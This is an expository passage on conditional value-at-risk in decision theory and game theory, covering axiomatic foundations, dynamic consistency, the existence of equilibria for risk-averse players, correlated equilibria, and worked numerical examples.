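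Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice Under Risk* (1987) offers a better defence. It replaces independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments, where mixing two payoffs means taking a weighted average of them at each quantile. Scaling A and B down to 70 percent of their payments mixes each with a sure 0 in this way. The CVaRs are then 1.05 for A and 0.7 for B, so A is still preferred.

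The Experimental Economics Center (2006) sets out Yaari's representation theorem. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a preference satisfies his axioms exactly when it ranks payoffs by

∫₀¹ f(P(X > t)) dt

for some continuous function f that never decreases. CVaR is the case f(p) = max(0, 1 − (1−p)/α). A prize of 3 with probability p then scores 3·f(p), after rescaling, and at α = 0.5 the values f(0.75) = 0.5 and f(0.525) = 0.05 give the scores of 1.5 and 0.15 above. An expected-utility maximiser takes probabilities at face value and transforms money, while Yaari's player takes money at face value and transforms probabilities. Galichon and Henry (2021), in *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks*, extend the theory to payoffs with several components, where the player again maximises a weighted sum of quantiles.

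CVaR and expected utility also agree more than this example suggests. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, recall a known result that, for payoffs, every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser likes X at least as much as Y exactly when CVaR_α(X) ≥ CVaR_α(Y) at every level α. So a CVaR maximiser never strictly prefers an option that all of them consider worse. A reversal is possible with A and B because risk-averse people disagree about them. Yaari's players are risk-averse exactly when their score is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

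This shows that CVaR belongs to a consistent theory of choice, but it won't persuade someone who regards independence as a requirement of rationality. That person will ask why a 30 percent chance of getting 0 whatever one does should affect a choice that matters only in the other 70 percent. The CVaR maximiser will answer that the choice is between whole distributions, and both include that chance of 0.

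### Outcomes above the tail and within it

At α = 0.05, the example's CVaR stays at −152 even if the outcome of 100, which has probability 0.90, is raised to a million. Monotonicity permits this because it only requires that the score not fall when an outcome improves. But few people would be indifferent between the two gambles.

The blended payoff is the simplest fix. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, raising the outcome of 100 by 10 adds 4.5 to the score, because the blend weights that outcome at half its original probability. A player could also maximise the mean subject to a floor on CVaR, or use the mean only to break ties. All three options give up CVaR as the sole objective, which seems reasonable.

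CVaR also doesn't depend on how payoffs are spread within the tail. With four equally likely states and α = 0.5, the payoffs (0, 2, 5, 9) and (3, 1, 8, 4) have CVaRs of 1 and 2. Their sum, (3, 3, 13, 13), has a CVaR of 3, which equals the sum of the separate CVaRs. The two payoffs offset each other's variation in the two worst states, but the player places no value on this hedge.

Wang and Zitikis argue that this additivity is desirable, at least for regulators. They show that four axioms single out CVaR among all measures defined on payoffs with a finite mean, up to a scale factor and provided that one can divide the states as finely as one likes. Three of the axioms, turned from losses into payoffs, are standard and hold for VaR too:

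- Monotonicity, as above.
- Law invariance: the score depends only on the distribution of the payoff.
- Prudence: if a sequence of approximations converges to the true payoff and their scores converge as well, the limit of the scores is no higher than the true score.

The fourth axiom, "no reward for concentration", requires that there be some event, such as a financial crisis, for which the score of X + Y equals the sum of the two scores whenever X and Y both have their worst payoffs in that event. The event turns out to have probability α. Wang and Zitikis don't assume concavity, but it follows from their axioms. Most other coherent measures still reward a portfolio whose large losses all arrive together.

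The daily returns of the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones in 2009 illustrate this. The six worst days out of 252 were the same for all three indices, so holding all three brought no diversification benefit as measured by CVaR at α = 6/252, or about 0.024. That is close to the 0.025 level that the Basel banking rules adopted when they replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk.

Wang and Zitikis say the case for CVaR depends on whether this axiom is the most desirable one to require. The axiom suits a regulator who worries about many banks failing in the same crisis. The case is weaker for a player in a game, who receives one payoff and may well care whether a bad year means a certain loss of 100 or a 50% chance of losing 200.

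### Reversal after news

The dispute about independence matters in practice when a player learns something between making a plan and carrying it out. In one example, a player with α = 0.5 faces four equally likely states and will learn whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | CVaR beforehand | CVaR after learning "1 or 2" | CVaR after learning "3 or 4" |
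|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | −1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Before the news, the player prefers Y to X but knows that they will prefer X afterward, whatever the news is. If the player starts with X, a trader can charge 0.4 to swap it for Y and, after the news, another 0.4 to swap it back. The player agrees both times and ends up with X minus 0.8 in every state.

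Artzner and colleagues gave a similar example in their 2002 paper, with α = 0.01. A risky payoff has a CVaR of 1 after either piece of news, the same as a sure payoff of 1, but its CVaR before the news is only 0.625. They trace the problem to the set of distributions from which CVaR lets the adversary choose. If the adversary uses one permitted distribution until the news arrives and then switches to another that depends on the news, the combined distribution may exceed the cap of 1/α. They call a set that always contains such combinations stable by pasting, and they note that this property is equivalent to being able to compute the score backwards, one step at a time.

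Other coherent measures share the problem. According to Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures depending only on the distribution that avoid it, unless one builds the measure specially for several periods. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* builds such measures by adding consistency over time as an axiom.

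One such construction computes CVaR after each possible piece of news and then takes the CVaR of those results. In the example, X scores 0 and Y scores −1 before the news, so the player prefers X throughout. But this nested score is much more cautious, because with α = 0.05 at each of two stages, the adversary can multiply a state's probability by up to 400, compared with 20 for a single CVaR. The score also depends on when the news arrives, even if the final payoffs have the same distribution.

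Alternatively, the player can keep the original plan and adjust α to fit it. Before the news, the worst reweighting for Y doubles the probabilities of states 1 and 2 and removes states 3 and 4. If the player learns that the state is 1 or 2, the adjusted level is α times the average reweighting factor on those states, 0.5·2 = 1. At level 1, CVaR is the plain mean, which is 1 for Y and 0 for X, so the player sticks with Y.

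A player who chooses once and learns nothing new before the payoff arrives can maximise CVaR without ever reversing that choice.

### Players who revise their caution

Liu applies the adjusted level to games of incomplete information, in which each player has a private type, such as a firm's own costs, and knows only the probabilities of the others' types. If all players maximise the mean and every type has positive probability, a strategy profile is an equilibrium before players learn their types if and only if it is one afterwards. Theorists can therefore analyse the game at whichever stage is easier. With CVaR, a profile can be an equilibrium at one stage but not at the other.

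In Liu's example, two players each have type G or H, and all four combinations are equally likely. Player 1 chooses S or D, and player 2 chooses s or d. After we convert Liu's losses to payoffs, both players maximise CVaR at α = 2/3. If they choose strategies before learning their types, one equilibrium has each player choose D or d as type G and S or s as type H. Player 1's payoffs across the four combinations are then −59, −11, −59 and −7, for a CVaR of −47, and every other strategy gives a lower CVaR.

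However, once player 1 learns the type, switching is better at the same level of 2/3, whichever type it is. The worst reweighting for the original plan multiplies the four probabilities by 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 0. The average factor is 1.25 for type G and 0.75 for type H, and multiplying 2/3 by these averages gives revised levels of 5/6 and 1/2.

| Player 1's type | Level | CVaR of D | CVaR of S | Better action |
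|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2/3 (unrevised) | −47 | −46 | S |
| G | 5/6 (revised) | −39.8 | −42.4 | D |
| H | 2/3 (unrevised) | −45 | −46 | D |
| H | 1/2 (revised) | −60 | −59 | S |

With the revised levels, both types carry out the plan, and by symmetry so does player 2. The type that carries more of the worst-case weight becomes less cautious, because the original plan already allowed for its bad outcomes.

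Liu proves that if a profile is an equilibrium after players revise their levels to fit it, it was also an equilibrium before the revision. The converse requires that every type have positive worst-case weight and that a player's ranking of two strategy profiles not reverse depending on which of the two the revision is based on.

The revised level depends on the profile the player had in mind, so it is not a fixed trait of the player. When Liu bases the revision on a different profile, player 1 again wants to switch in both cases, and the equilibrium disappears. A modeller must therefore know both α and each player's starting plan to predict behaviour after players learn their types.

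Liu also shows that risk aversion can stand in for disagreement. When mean-maximising players hold beliefs about each other's types that could not all come from one shared distribution, any equilibrium of their game is also an equilibrium of some game with a shared distribution and coherent, risk-averse players. The risk measures need not be CVaR, and because Liu builds them to fit the particular equilibrium, the result is little help in predicting how such players would behave in another game.

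## Mixed strategies and the existence of equilibrium

Every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies and maximise their mean payoffs. Whether this remains true for players who maximise CVaR depends on which random events the CVaR covers. When players mix, a player's payoff depends on the player's own random choice, the other players' random choices and the state ξ. There are two common ways to score it:

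- Whole-lottery CVaR treats all three sources of chance alike. The player works out the probability of every final payoff and takes the CVaR of that distribution.
- State-by-state CVaR averages over the players' random choices first. The player computes the expected payoff in each state and takes the CVaR of those expected payoffs across states.

Whole-lottery CVaR and state-by-state CVaR are equal if nobody randomises. Otherwise state-by-state CVaR is at least as high, because replacing the payoffs within a state by their mean cannot increase the average shortfall below any threshold. Some games have no equilibrium under whole-lottery CVaR, but every finite game has one under state-by-state CVaR.

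### Mixing under whole-lottery CVaR

A player who uses whole-lottery CVaR never gains by mixing. Suppose the player chooses action T with probability p and action B otherwise, and let G_T(z) and G_B(z) be the expressions inside the variational formula for T alone and for B alone. The payoff distribution of the mix is a weighted average of the two separate distributions, so

CVaR(mix) = max over z of { p·G_T(z) + (1−p)·G_B(z) } ≤ p·CVaR(T) + (1−p)·CVaR(B)

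The left side has to use one threshold z for both actions, while the right side uses the best threshold for each, so CVaR is convex in the player's own probabilities. This doesn't contradict the concavity axiom, which is about averaging payoffs within a state, not probabilities. For p strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only if T and B share a best threshold.

The following game shows the consequences at α = 0.5. Row chooses T or B, Column chooses L or R, and each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's. The payoffs don't depend on any outside state.

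| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose Column plays L with probability 2/3. Then T gives 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 otherwise. Its worst half consists of the zeros and a 1/6 probability of 3, so its CVaR is (3/6)/0.5 = 1. B gives 1 with probability 2/3, which fills the whole worst half, so its CVaR is also 1. An even mix of T and B gives 0 with probability 1/6, 1 with probability 1/3, 2 with probability 1/6 and 3 with probability 1/3. Its worst half consists of the zeros and the ones, so its CVaR is (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3. Row would therefore give up as much as 1/3 in payoff to avoid tossing a fair coin between two equally good actions. Other mixes of T and B also have a CVaR below 1.

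T is strictly better for Row when Column plays L with probability above 2/3, and B is strictly better when the probability is lower, so Row always plays a single action. If Row plays T, Column's best reply is R, and Row's best reply to R is B. If Row plays B, Column's best reply is L, and Row's best reply to L is T. The game therefore has no equilibrium. If both players maximised the mean instead, they would each mix evenly in equilibrium.

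The same game has no equilibrium at any α between 0 and 1. T and B tie when Column plays L with probability 1 − 2α/3 for α up to 0.6, and (3 − α)/4 above that. At the tie, the best threshold is always 3 for T and never above 2 for B, so mixing is always worse for Row than playing either one alone. The loss is small when α is near 1. At α = 0.99, if Row mixes evenly and Column plays L with probability 0.5025, Row can gain only about 0.005 by deviating and Column can gain nothing, so the profile is a good approximate equilibrium.

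### Which games still have an equilibrium

If the payoffs involve no outside randomness, every pure equilibrium of mean-maximising players is still an equilibrium when the players maximise CVaR instead. A player who deviates to a mixed strategy gets a random payoff whose CVaR is at most its mean, and that mean is at most the certain payoff from not deviating.

An equilibrium in which someone mixes is much harder to sustain. If a convex function reaches its maximum at a mix of several actions, it must be constant over all mixes of those actions. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) uses this fact in its analysis of risk-averse players. Under whole-lottery CVaR, every action in the mix must then have the same CVaR, and they must all share a best threshold.

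The game of Matching Pennies meets both conditions. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player whose opponent mixes evenly is equally likely to win or lose whatever they do, so they have no reason to avoid mixing. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) studies a game in which Row wins *a* from Column at one combination of actions, *b* at the opposite combination, and nothing otherwise. Even mixing is an equilibrium when *a* = *b*, but if *a* and *b* differ at all and at least one player strictly dislikes randomising, there is no equilibrium.

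Games without an equilibrium, like Crawford's, are not rare when players instead maximise certain functions of the mean and variance. *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* (Brautbar, Kearns and Syed, 2010) proves this for functions that are convex in the player's own probabilities, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If all the payoffs of a two-player game are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that the game has an equilibrium in which anyone mixes is zero. This is because a player will mix only between actions that have the same mean and the same variance. With two actions each, the opponent's one probability would have to solve two equations at once. Such random games therefore have only pure equilibria, if any, and these are also equilibria for players who maximise the mean.

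This theorem doesn't cover CVaR, but whole-lottery CVaR also imposes two conditions on a player who mixes, a tie in value and a shared threshold. Deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium when both players use whole-lottery CVaR is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can settle every case, even if the payoffs are small whole numbers. Mavronicolas and Monien prove the same for players who minimise mean cost plus a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation, by building a version of Crawford's game into a larger game.

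Convexity alone doesn't prevent an equilibrium from existing. Mavronicolas and Monien point out that equilibria always exist if each player scores a gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an expected-utility maximiser would accept in its place. For a risk-averse player, this score is also convex in the probabilities. But it ranks gambles the same way expected utility does, so a player who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between them and any mixture of them.

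### Uncertainty without coin tosses

Crawford's own solution is to replace Nash equilibrium with an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which each player's belief about what the other will do puts probability only on the other's best replies. Nash's definition requires a player who mixes to be as uncertain about their own action as everyone else is, which Crawford finds somewhat counterintuitive.

The game above has such an equilibrium at α = 0.5. Row believes that Column will play L with probability 2/3, and Column believes that Row will play T with probability 1/2. Given these beliefs, T and B are both best replies for Row, and L and R are both best replies for Column. Row picks one of the two actions, and Column doesn't know which.

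Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players know each other's preferences and those preferences are continuous. If no player dislikes mixing, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as an ordinary equilibrium. The concept also avoids a common objection to mixed strategies, that business people don't toss coins to make decisions. Volij's *Epistemic Conditions for Equilibrium in Beliefs Without Independence* extends an earlier result about what players must know about one another for their beliefs to form an equilibrium, so that players need not maximise expected utility.

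The weakness is that nothing in the theory makes Row choose T half of the time. Column is indifferent only when believing that Row plays T with probability exactly 1/2, but Row has no reason to make that belief accurate. Ordinary mixed equilibria have the same weakness, since there too a player is indifferent between the actions in the mix, but here Row also prefers not to randomise.

In *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) trace the problem to the order in which a player imagines the random choices. Suppose Row imagines tossing a coin first and learning Column's action afterwards. Row can then value T and B separately, at 1 each, and a toss between two things worth 1 is itself worth 1. Dekel and colleagues prove that every two-player game has an equilibrium if both players reason this way. If players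 instead imagine their own toss coming second, an equilibrium may not exist. In Dekel and colleagues' example, one player's score is exactly CVaR at level 0.5, though they describe it in terms of Yaari's theory.

*Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games* (2020) defines equilibrium in a way that fits the coin-first view. Travel times are uncertain, and each vehicle may mix in any proportions, but only over the routes with the best CVaR. Because a vehicle's own randomising is not penalised, an equilibrium always exists.

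### When a third party tosses the coin

Players also don't randomize for themselves in a correlated equilibrium. A third party draws an action for each player from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by taking a different action from the one they were told. Brautbar and colleagues show that one exists whenever each player's score is convex in the player's own probabilities, as whole-lottery CVaR is.

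The proof, credited to Crawford, alters the game by replacing each mix's true score with the weighted average of its actions' scores. The altered scores are linear in the player's own probabilities, so the altered game has an ordinary equilibrium, from which the third party draws the actions it recommends. Each recommended action is at least as good as any mix in the altered game. By convexity, a mix's true score is never higher than its altered score, so the recommended action is also at least as good as any mix in the original game.

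In the game above, the third party would choose T with probability 1/2 and L with probability 2/3. The two choices are independent, so this differs from an ordinary mixed strategy profile only in who randomises.

Correlation can still make the players better off. Brautbar and colleagues illustrate this for mean-variance players with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Correlation also helps when the players use CVaR at α = 0.5. If the third party draws the two actions independently, then in the symmetric equilibrium it tells each driver not to swerve with probability 1/6, and each driver's CVaR before hearing the recommendation is about 4.56. The third party can instead tell both drivers to swerve with probability 5/7 and only one of them with probability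 2/7, choosing either driver with equal probability. The drivers then never collide, and this CVaR rises to about 4.86.

### Why state-by-state CVaR guarantees an equilibrium

Gangwani and Sinha define their games with state-by-state CVaR, a special case of coherent utility measures. When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff in each state is linear in the player's own probabilities. Since CVaR is concave in payoffs, the CVaR of a mixed strategy is at least the weighted average of the CVaRs of its actions.

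The existence of an equilibrium follows in four steps:

1. The score is continuous, because CVaR never changes by more than the largest change in any state. A player therefore always has at least one best reply to the others' strategies.
2. The score is concave in the player's own probabilities, so any mix of two best replies is also a best reply. The set of best replies is therefore convex.
3. If the others' strategies converge to some limit, and the player's best replies to them converge too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the strategies. This again follows from continuity.
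4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that a rule with these three properties, which assigns a set of profiles to each profile, has a profile that belongs to its own set. In that profile every player is playing a best reply to the others, so it is an equilibrium.

Whole-lottery CVaR fails at step 2. When Column plays L with probability 2/3 in the game above, T and B are both best replies, but no mix of the two is a best reply.

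Gangwani and Sinha credit the theorem to Qu and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for any set of distributions under which the mean payoffs stay bounded. This condition always holds for a player who works from finitely many samples, because the adversary can only reweight the observed states. An equilibrium also requires players to predict one another, so *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* explicitly assumes that each player's level of caution is fixed rather than chosen strategically, and that every player knows the others' levels.

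State-by-state CVaR guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it ignores any risk that the players create for each other. The game that had no equilibrium earlier has no outside state, so state-by-state CVaR equals the mean there, and both players mixing evenly is an equilibrium. Row then gets 0 a quarter of the time but still values the game at 1.5, as a risk-neutral player would.

### A game that no payoff matrix can represent

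Gangwani and Sinha illustrate their model with a game that has two equally likely states. Row chooses U or D, Column chooses L or R, and both receive the same payoff.

| | L in state 1 | R in state 1 | L in state 2 | R in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, state-by-state CVaR is the expected payoff in the worse of the two states. Any pair of single actions pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so it is worth 0. If Row mixes evenly, the expected payoff is 1/2 in both states whatever Column does, so the profile is worth 1/2. If u is the probability of U and l is the probability of L, both players' score is

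1/2 − (1/2)·|(1 − 2u)(1 − 2l)|

This reaches its maximum of 1/2 whenever u or l equals 1/2. The equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles in which at least one player mixes evenly.

Whole-lottery CVaR, by contrast, is 0 in every profile, because the final payoff is 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each whatever the players do. Every profile is therefore an equilibrium, and mixing makes no difference.

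With ordinary players, the payoffs of each combination of actions are enough to compute everything else by averaging. This does not work for CVaR. In this example, a table of the CVaR of each combination would contain only zeros, so U and L would appear to be an equilibrium, but Row can raise the score from 0 to 1/2 by mixing. Gangwani and Sinha prove that the true score of a profile is never below the average taken from such a table, and this example shows that it can be higher. They therefore treat each mixed strategy as a single action, which gives every player a continuous range of actions.

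In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, each action in a player's mix also earns the equilibrium payoff. That fails here, since U and D are each worth 0 against L while the even mix is worth 1/2. The property does hold for mean payoffs under suitable worst-case weights on the states. With a weight of 1/2 on each state, U and D both have a mean payoff of 1/2.

### Redefining correlated equilibrium

The usual test for a correlated equilibrium also fails, because it checks only whether a player would rather switch from the recommended action to another single action. This is enough for players who maximise the mean, because a mix can't beat the best action in it. It is also enough under whole-lottery CVaR, where mixing never helps.

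Suppose the third party recommends either (U, L) or (D, R), each with probability 1/2. When Row hears U, Row knows that Column has heard L. U and D are then both worth 0 to Row, so the recommendation passes the usual test. But Row would rather ignore it and mix evenly between U and D, which is worth 1/2.

Gangwani and Sinha therefore let the third party recommend mixed strategies. A player may respond with any rule φ that replaces each recommended strategy with another, and a distribution over profiles x is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every rule φ,

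E[ρ_i(φ(x_i), x_−i)] ≤ E[ρ_i(x_i, x_−i)]

Here ρ_i is player i's score, x_i is that player's strategy, x_−i is the other players' strategies, and the mean is over the third party's draw. Players are therefore risk-averse about the state but risk-neutral about the draw. A correlated equilibrium always exists, because the third party can recommend the same ordinary equilibrium every time.

Such distributions can also be more complicated than in ordinary games. In the two-state game, for example, the third party could always tell Row to mix evenly and tell Column to play L with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is a correlated equilibrium with infinitely many strategies. Gangwani and Sinha leave open how to compute correlated equilibria in these games and whether one with only a few strategies always exists.

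### Which score fits which situation

State-by-state CVaR is the natural score if the players meet many times while the state stays the same. Suppose both players mix evenly in the two-state game for n rounds, and consider the whole-lottery CVaR of the average payoff per round, with every coin toss included:

| Rounds in the same state | Both mix evenly | Single actions throughout |
|---|---|---|
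| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0 |

When the state stays the same across rounds, only the coin tosses average out, so whole-lottery CVaR of the average approaches the state-by-state score. An example is a shop chain that varies its prices at random across hundreds of stores in a season when demand is either strong or weak everywhere. If the state were drawn independently in every round, it would average out too. Single actions would also score 0.46 after 100 rounds, and the mean would be a good enough guide.

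The score also suits players whose "probabilities" are shares of something, such as a budget, provided that payoffs grow in proportion to the share. In the first game, if Row put a quarter of a budget into T and the rest into B, the payoff would be 1.5 whether Column played L or R. If Row instead played T with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, and Column played L with probability 2/3, Row's whole-lottery CVaR would be only 5/6.

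State-by-state CVaR is harder to defend for a single encounter. In the two-state game, even mixing and a single action both give a 50 percent chance of 1 and a 50 percent chance of 0. A player who plays once, trusts those odds and cares only about the final payoff has no reason to value one strategy at 1/2 and the other at 0.

A player who doubts the odds has a reason to randomise. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, explain it with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing 1 dollar if the colours match and winning 1 dollar if they differ. If the player names red, the worst case is that every ball is red, and the loss is certain. If the player picks the colour by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the expected result is 0 even in the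 worst case. This benefit requires that the contents of the urn not depend on how the coin falls.

Delage and colleagues also give an example in which a manager must choose one of five projects but knows their odds of success only roughly. The best single project has a worst-case mean value of $0.50 million, while a random choice among three of the projects has one of $1.48 million. When the probabilities are known, they find that randomising has no such advantage under most risk measures. Mean-semideviation is an exception even though it is coherent, so coherence doesn't determine whether a player will want to randomise.

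Players who gain from mixing also need a way to commit to the result. If Column plays L in the two-state game and Row's coin comes up U, playing U is now worth 0 and tossing again is worth 1/2, so Row would want to toss again and would never act. Row needs a mechanism that carries out the result automatically, or must treat the original plan as binding.

Whole-lottery CVaR fits a player who acts once, accepts the stated probabilities and has to live with the outcome, such as a small firm deciding whether to enter a market while a larger rival makes its own decision. For such players, an equilibrium in beliefs is more plausible than one in which they randomize. But experiments don't show that people generally dislike mixing. In one that Crawford describes, 45 percent of the rankings of gambles violated the independence axiom. Of these, 59 percent were consistent with a taste for mixing, which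 a player who uses whole-lottery CVaR would never show, and 41 percent with a distaste for it.

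## How risk aversion moves an equilibrium, and how equilibria are computed

When one player in a game becomes more cautious, the others may change their strategies in response, and the cautious player can end up with less even in the bad states. This can be worked out by hand in small games. Larger games need numerical methods, and the standard algorithm for two-player games no longer works when players are risk-averse. Unless stated otherwise, players in this section use the blended payoff with state-by-state CVaR, so they average over everyone's random choices within each state before computing CVaR across states.

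### A game with one risky payoff

Gangwani and Sinha take the following game from earlier work by Peng and colleagues. The state ξ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and it affects only Row's payoff at (T, L), which is 0 or 2.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 + ξ, 3 | 0, 2 |
| B | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

Let x be the probability that Row plays T and y the probability that Column plays L. Column gets 3x from L and 1 + x from R, so Column is willing to mix only if x = 1/2.

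For Row, B has an expected payoff of 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1 in both states. T gives 0 in the bad state and 2y in the good one, for a mean of y. If α is at most 0.5, the worst fraction α lies entirely in the bad state, so the CVaR of T is 0 and its blended payoff is (1 − γ)y. The bad state is the same one whatever the players do, so the blended payoff of a mix is the weighted average of the two lines. Row is therefore willing to mix when

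(1 − γ)y = 3y − 1, which gives y = 1/(2 + γ)

This is the only equilibrium. If y were lower, Row would play T, and Column's best reply to T is L. If y were higher, Row would play B, and Column's best reply to B is R.

| γ | y | Row's payoff if ξ = −1 | Row's payoff if ξ = 1 | Mean | Variance | Blended payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/25 | 1/5 |
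| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 0 |

As γ rises from 0 to 1, the variance of Row's payoff across the two states falls by more than half. But Row's mean payoff falls by two thirds, and the payoff in the bad state, which Row is trying to protect, falls from 1/4 to 0.

### Why Row's caution backfires

Only Column's strategy changes. Row's strategy has to keep Column willing to mix, and Column's payoffs contain neither ξ nor γ, so x stays at 1/2.

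If Column kept playing L half the time, Row would lose nothing by being cautious. T would give 0 or 1 depending on the state, while B would give 1/2 in both, so a cautious Row would play B. But Column's best reply to B is R, which gives Row −1. Row is willing to mix again only when Column plays R often enough to make B less attractive. A drop of 0.01 in y lowers the value of B by 0.03 and the value of T by at most 0.01.

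The variance falls because the players reach the risky combination (T, L) less often, with probability 1/6 instead of 1/4. Column gets 1.5 at every γ.

The result also depends on Column knowing how cautious Row is. If Column wrongly believed that γ was 0 and played L half the time, Row could play B and get 1/2 in both states, so Row would like to hide its caution.

The variances in the table leave out the players' random choices. When they are included, the variance of Row's final payoff falls only from 1.5 to about 1.31, and the chance of getting −1 rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Gangwani and Sinha describe Row's VaR as a payoff Row is guaranteed with probability at least 1 − α. That guarantee applies to the expected payoff in a state, so a single play can still end at −1.

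### Larger values of α

Below 0.5, changing α has no effect, since the tail contains only the bad state. Above 0.5, the tail also takes in part of the good state. The CVaR of T rises to (2 − 1/α)y, and Row's condition for mixing becomes

y = α/(2α + γ(1 − α))

Row does better in both states when it is less cautious. With γ = 1 and α = 0.75, Column plays L with probability y = 3/7, and Row's mean payoff is about 0.36 and its bad-state payoff about 0.14. For any α up to 0.5, these payoffs are 0.17 and 0. As α approaches 1, y returns to 1/2 and Row does as well as a player who maximises the mean.

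Row's VaR jumps from the bad-state payoff to the good-state payoff at α = 0.5, while the equilibrium strategies and Row's blended payoff change continuously.

### A game where caution protects the players

Risk aversion doesn't always leave players worse off. In the two-state game of the previous section, both players get 1 if their actions suit the state and 0 otherwise. Suppose state 1, in which (U, L) and (D, R) give each player 1, has probability 0.6. Players who maximise the mean can settle on (U, L), which gives them 0.6 on average but 0 in state 2.

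Gangwani and Sinha analyse this version with the mean-semideviation measure, which subtracts a multiple of the average shortfall below the mean. The average shortfall of (U, L) is 0.4·0.6 = 0.24. With a multiple of 0.2, (U, L) scores 0.552 and is still an equilibrium. With a multiple of 0.8, it scores 0.408, less than the 0.5 that either player can secure by mixing evenly, so it is no longer an equilibrium. The remaining equilibria are those in which at least one player mixes evenly. With the blended payoff and α up to 0.4, (U, L) likewise stops being an equilibrium once γ exceeds 1/6.

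The players' mean payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but the payoff in the worse state rises from 0 to 0.5. Both players want the same thing here, so neither exploits the other's caution.

### Five samples from a prisoner's dilemma

Gangwani and Sinha also tested whether cautious players do better when they know the game only from a few samples. This experiment used mean-semideviation, not CVaR. The true game is a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs vary across three states:

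| State | Probability | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Gangwani and Sinha drew five samples, computed an equilibrium of the sampled game, and measured how its strategies performed on 10,000 fresh draws. They repeated this 100 times. A larger penalty on shortfalls generally raised the players' mean payoff on the fresh draws, though not steadily, and the worst-case payoff fell. They compare the improvement to the one a single decision-maker gets from penalising variance, which guards against relying too much on a small sample.

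Another possible explanation is that caution changes the incentives even when players know the true probabilities. Defecting is better on average whatever the other player does, so players who maximise the mean both defect and get 0.75. But in state 2, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of 3. Once the multiple exceeds about 0.5, a second equilibrium appears in which each player cooperates about 78 percent of the time and gets about 1.84 on average. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from better use of scarce data.

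The gain is smaller under the blended payoff. For α up to 0.25 and γ above about 0.34, the true game has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates about 37 percent of the time and the mean payoff is about 1.18. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under both measures, so the results also depend on which equilibrium the solver finds. Gangwani and Sinha give this as one reason the improvement isn't steady.

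### From best replies to a complementarity program

If the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's best reply solves the linear program for a single decision, with the blended payoff as its objective. State k has probability p_k and gives the player an expected payoff of r_k. The player chooses a mixed strategy, the threshold z and the shortfalls s_k to

maximise (1 − γ)·(p₁r₁ + … + p_K r_K) + γ·[z − (1/α)·(p₁s₁ + … + p_K s_K)]

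subject to s_k ≥ z − r_k and s_k ≥ 0 for every state k. With K samples, each sample counts as a state with p_k = 1/K.

A solution is optimal exactly when there are weights λ₁, …, λ_K that satisfy certain conditions. The weights are the imaginary adversary's share of the probabilities. They add up to γ, and each lies between 0 and γp_k/α. The other conditions all take the same form, in which at least one of two non-negative quantities must be zero:

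- λ_k is zero, or the shortfall s_k equals z − r_k.
- s_k is zero, or λ_k is at its cap.
- An action has probability zero, or no other action has a higher risk-adjusted value. This value is (1 − γ) times the action's mean payoff plus the sum over states of λ_k times its payoff in state k.

Mathematicians call such an either-or requirement a complementarity condition. In the game with ξ, when γ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the equilibrium has λ = 0.5 on the bad state and 0 on the good one, z = 0.1, and no shortfalls. The risk-adjusted values are 0.5·0.4 + 0.5·0 = 0.2 for T and 3·0.4 − 1 = 0.2 for B, so Row may play both.

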